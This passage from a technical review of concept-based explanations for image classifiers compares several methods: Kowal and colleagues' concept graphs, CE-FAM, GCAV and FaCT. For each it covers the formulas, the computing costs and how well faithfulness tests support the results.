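The third step is a version of TCAV in which closeness to a later concept takes the place of the logit. Let $a$ be a segment's activations at the earlier layer, $f$ the part of the network between the two layers, $q$ the centre of the later concept and $v$ the CAV of the earlier one. The sensitivity is

$$S=-\nabla_a\lVert f(a)-q\rVert_2\cdot v$$

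The sensitivity is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to $q$. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their explanation requires one.) The weight of an edge is the share of the later concept's segments with positive sensitivity.

The edges from the last layer to the class are ordinary TCAV scores. In ResNet-50, only affine steps follow that layer, so Theorem 1 applies and each of these edges is 0 or 1 in a single run. As a result, most differences in strength between the final concepts don't appear in this network's graph. Edges between earlier layers don't have this problem, because the gradient of the distance varies from segment to segment.

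These earlier edges provide information that the last layer alone does not. In GoogLeNet's graph for the class "jay", the last layer has one concept for blue jays, another for other jays, and some for the background. The bird concepts depend on bird parts from an earlier layer, but also on branches and other background, while the background concepts depend only on background. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would find the blue jay concept but not learn that branches help activate it.

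Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine why ResNet-50 had classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. They compared segments of the picture with the concepts in both classes' graphs. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the network's four stages onwards. The last stage alone would have shown the mismatch, but not how early it began. They say the hood and background "may" have caused the error, and this caution is justified because they didn't remove the hood to see whether the prediction changed.

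### Hours for one class

On average, a graph of four layers took 15 minutes to compute on one Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card, and a graph of all layers took 36 hours. At that rate, graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about ten days with four layers and about four years with all layers.

VGG16, one of the three networks that Kowal and colleagues analysed at every layer, has only 13 convolutional layers, but computation time grows much faster than the number of layers. A likely reason is that each segment can split again at every earlier layer. The number of edges also grows with the product of the numbers of concepts in the connected layers. Each edge needs its own gradients because its target is a particular later concept, so one backward pass from the logit isn't enough.

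The evidence that the graphs are faithful is thin, considering the effort they require. In tests on 50 classes, subtracting a concept's direction from the activations lowered accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. This test is easy to pass, at least in networks with non-negative activations, because every cluster centre then points partly towards the average activation, and subtracting a large amount of the average would harm almost any prediction.

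In a second test, Kowal and colleagues averaged the edge weights along all paths from a concept to the class. They then ran the concept's segments through the network on their own and added up the class logits. Concepts with stronger paths tended to have higher totals. But the total also depends on how many segments a concept has, so a common concept can have a high total without being strong evidence for the class. The result supports the paths on average but does not test individual edges, such as the one from branch to blue jay.

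### How much the last layer leaves out

Kowal and colleagues counted the concepts at every layer of three networks. The number peaked at about 20 per class, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the way through, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. Taken literally, these counts would mean that the last layer is missing about nine tenths of the concepts present at the peak.

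The method probably causes part of this fall. In ResNet-50, the average segment covers 4 per cent of the picture at the first stage and 48 per cent at the last. If each picture consists of two large segments, clustering them will tend to produce two concepts. CRAFT finds 25 concepts at a similar depth because the analyst sets that number. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much information the last layer has lost.

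Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, directly compare the last stage of ResNet-50 with all four stages. They train a small extra network to convert the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation of the same picture. Comparing the result with CLIP's representation of a word such as "green" gives a concept score, and the gradients of that score highlight where the concept appears in the picture. They check these regions against hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts, colours and materials. Their accuracy measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one, and a region that scores above 0.5 counts as a hit.

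| Model supplying the concepts | Hit rate, last stage only | Hit rate, all four stages |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| SigLIP, a newer alternative | 27.4% | 29.5% |

The earlier stages helped only slightly. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that colours depend especially on the lower layers, and that objects, parts and materials benefit from the third stage as well as the last. Part of the gain may come from sharper maps, because the first stage has a 56 × 56 grid and the last only 7 × 7. The last stage's activations could still encode a colour even if the grid is too coarse to outline it.

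Locating a concept doesn't show that the classifier uses it, so Kuroki and Yamasaki mask the channels that matter most to the concept, one after another, and record how far the class probability falls. This works at any stage of the network, whereas most methods measure contributions only at the layer just before the final linear map. Nobody knows the correct contributions for an ordinary network, so they evaluate their measurements only on examples.

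In one of these examples, Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the explanation by changing the image, which the tricycle analysis did not do. ResNet-50 had classified an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When they masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the network classified the bird correctly. This is much better evidence about the cause of the error than a match between segments and concepts, although it concerns a single picture.

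### Training the layers to agree

*GCAV* treats the contradictory TCAV scores of different layers as a fault to correct. It combines the CAVs from all the layers into one global vector in three stages of training:

1. An autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length, 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 and 2,048 for ResNet50V2. Its decoder can turn the numbers back into a vector for the layer.
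2. A second network aligns the compressed CAVs. Training moves the versions of "striped" from different layers closer together and pushes them away from CAVs that separate one random set of pictures from another.
3. An attention network decides how much weight each layer should have and averages the aligned versions into a single global CAV.

The decoders then project the global CAV back to every layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores with the projected vectors as usual. If $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are these scores, the third stage minimises a loss proportional to

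$$3\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)+\big(1-\cos(\tilde v_l,v_l')\big)$$

where $\tilde v_l$ is the projected global vector at layer $l$ and $v_l'$ is the vector decoded from that layer's own aligned CAV. The first term rewards equal scores, and the second discourages the projected vector from drifting too far from the concept.

The table shows the results for the class "zebra". The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary between layers.

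| Network | Concept | Mean, TCAV | Mean, GCAV | Std. deviation, TCAV | Std. deviation, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| | Dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| | Zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
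| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| | Dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |
| | Zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

The variation fell in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept, including those for two other classes, spider web and honeycomb. This is expected because the training minimises this variation directly. The drop shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the new scores are more faithful.

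The results depend heavily on how the analyst weights the two terms of the loss. For striped zebras in GoogLeNet, equal weights produced a standard deviation of 0.172, barely below the 0.185 of ordinary TCAV. Giving the second term three times the weight of the first produced 0.192, slightly worse than ordinary TCAV. The mean scores with these two weightings were 0.820 and 0.841, compared with 0.699 with the default weights. The network and the concept were the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the weights.

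Without the terms that preserve the concept, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores contained no information about stripes.

Some differences between layers' scores are real. In the earlier example of a stripe detector followed by a threshold, the correct score was 0.7 before the threshold and 1 after it, so a method that makes the two equal must get at least one wrong. The variance term in *GCAV* penalises real differences in the same way as those caused by noisy CAVs. An analyst can reduce only the noise by averaging over more random sets at each layer.

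*GCAV* also claims to suppress concepts it treats as irrelevant to zebras, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged", but the evidence is mixed. In GoogLeNet, the scores for both fell, but so did the score for "striped". In ResNet50V2, "zigzagged" ended with the same score as "striped", and in MobileNetV2 it still scored higher.

A test with manipulated concept pictures is more informative because the correct result is known. An attacker alters the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resemble those of "striped" pictures. The network stays the same, so its reliance on dots can't have changed. At the attacked layer, the ordinary score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the GCAV score from 0.37 to 0.53. Combining layers therefore protected the score at the attacked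 layer fairly well, but the average score much less.

None of this saves computation, because the analyst still has to fit CAVs at every layer before training the autoencoders. The autoencoders are also large. If ResNet50V2's last convolutional output has 100,352 activations, compressing its CAVs to 2,048 numbers takes about 206 million weights in the encoder's first step alone. The experiments ran on a cluster with four A100 graphics cards, but the researchers still had to halve the compressed length for ResNet50V2 to avoid running out of memory.

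### A network in which contributions add up at any layer

At the penultimate layer, the concepts' contributions add up to the logit because the head is linear. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the network so that the same kind of sum exists at every layer. They use B-cos networks, which replace the usual linear step, constant and ReLU with units of the form

$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat w,x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

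Here $x$ is the unit's input, $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1, and $B$ is a fixed number above 1. The cosine factor weakens the response to inputs that don't line up with the weights. For any given picture, this factor is a constant, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Applying many such layers is then equivalent to multiplying by one matrix, which is different for each picture.

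At the chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activations into concept strengths $u_k$ and rebuilds the activations from them. The rest of the network receives only the rebuilt version, and the logit is

$$y=\sum_k \tilde w_k(u)\,u_k$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution to the logit. With ordinary concept discovery, some of the logit comes from the part of the activations that cannot be reconstructed from the concepts. FaCT does not pass that part to the later layers, so the concept contributions account for the whole logit.

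The same calculation traces a late concept back to earlier ones, or to individual pixels. In a school bus example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplied 4.3 per cent of the logit. An early "curve" concept supplied 2.9 per cent of the activation of a late "wheel" concept, a connection that a last-layer explanation can't include.

Contributions that add up exactly to the output don't necessarily predict what happens when a concept is removed. For example, suppose a unit with $B=2$ and weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives two concepts with strengths of 3 and 4. The input lines up perfectly with the weights, so the concepts contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to an output of 5. Removing the second concept reduces the weighted sum to 1.8, but it also reduces the cosine from 1 to 0.6. The new output is 1.08, a drop of 3.92 instead of 3.2. The contributions describe how the network computed the original output,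 and removing a concept changes the effective weights, which the cosine scales, as well as the strengths.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a deletion test on 400 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes. Removing concepts in order of their FaCT contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them by saliency score or Sobol index, especially at earlier layers. This supports FaCT's ranking, but the baselines were weak. Saliency uses the gradient and ignores how strong a concept is in the picture. The Sobol estimates used only 4 starting masks, compared with 32 in CRAFT, because the dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. Even 4 masks required more than 32,000 runs per picture.

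The steepest drops at early layers came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every picture, which ruined the output. These concepts were probably always active because the autoencoder used them to rebuild the average activation. When the researchers exempted them from deletion, the sharp drop disappeared, although FaCT still gave the best ranking. A concept that is always active can be important to the calculation without helping to explain why the network chose one class over another.

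Exact contributions don't guarantee that people can understand the concepts. In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as more interpretable than single channels of the B-cos network, at both early and late layers. Highlighting the relevant pixels further raised the ratings of some early concepts, including an upward-facing curve that gained 2.5 points on a five-point scale. Some concepts still had low ratings, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

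Explaining their main example of a mistake, a basketball picture that the network classified as volleyball, required only the last block. The concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, while other concepts contributed to only one. For a question about two competing classes, a late layer with a dictionary shared between the classes may be enough. Earlier layers are needed to find out what activates the "jersey" concept.

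### What the changed network costs

FaCT can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use. The owner has to replace it with a B-cos network and then insert the autoencoder, and the explanation applies only to the new network. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent compared with the same B-cos network without it. The total change in accuracy also includes any difference between the B-cos network and the one it replaces.

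Nearly all the extra computation from adding an autoencoder happens during training, and the finished network runs only slightly slower. DenseNet-121 processed 50,000 images in 104 seconds without an autoencoder and in 108 to 112 seconds with one, depending on the layer.

For each layer, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues collected up to 170 GB of activations and trained autoencoders for 16 epochs. They tried two learning rates, two dictionary sizes and usually three levels of sparsity, so a layer usually took 12 training runs. At ResNet-50's last stage, an autoencoder with 16,384 concepts has about 67 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-50 itself.

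Covering all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 this way would take about 190 training runs. With 16,384 concepts per block, the finished autoencoders would have about 495 million weights, roughly 20 times as many as the network they explain. Storing all the training activations at once could take up to 2.7 TB. An analyst can reduce these requirements by using smaller dictionaries or reusing the best settings from one layer, but the concepts found in other layers may be worse.

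Accuracy could also fall when several autoencoders replace the activations in sequence, because each passes its errors on to the next. The published figures are for one autoencoder at a time. The dictionaries also depend somewhat on the settings. Dictionaries trained on the same DenseNet layer with different sparsity levels had a similarity score of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one.

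Parchami-Araghi and colleagues expect FaCT to work for language models too, because other researchers have already applied B-cos layers and sparse autoencoders to them. They tested FaCT only on image classifiers, so the accuracy and timing figures shouldn't be assumed to hold for text.

### Tests with a known bias

Researchers can compare early and late explanations more convincingly by using a network whose bias they already know. Fel and colleagues did part of this when they tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions. In one task, participants had to discover the bias of a classifier for huskies and wolves. Over three sessions, those who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 94 per cent of the classifier's decisions on new pictures, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw ACE's concepts and 62 per cent for those who saw no explanations.

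In a harder task with two species of fox, CRAFT didn't help. Participants predicted 52 per cent of the model's decisions with its explanations and 60 per cent without any. The benchmark compares explanation methods, not layers, so it doesn't show whether concepts from an earlier layer would have helped.

Researchers could use the captioned photographs from Kim and colleagues' validation of TCAV to test which layer's explanation comes closest to each network's measured reliance on the caption. Early layers might represent the caption as a set of edges that no single concept captures, while late layers might already have merged it with other evidence for the class.
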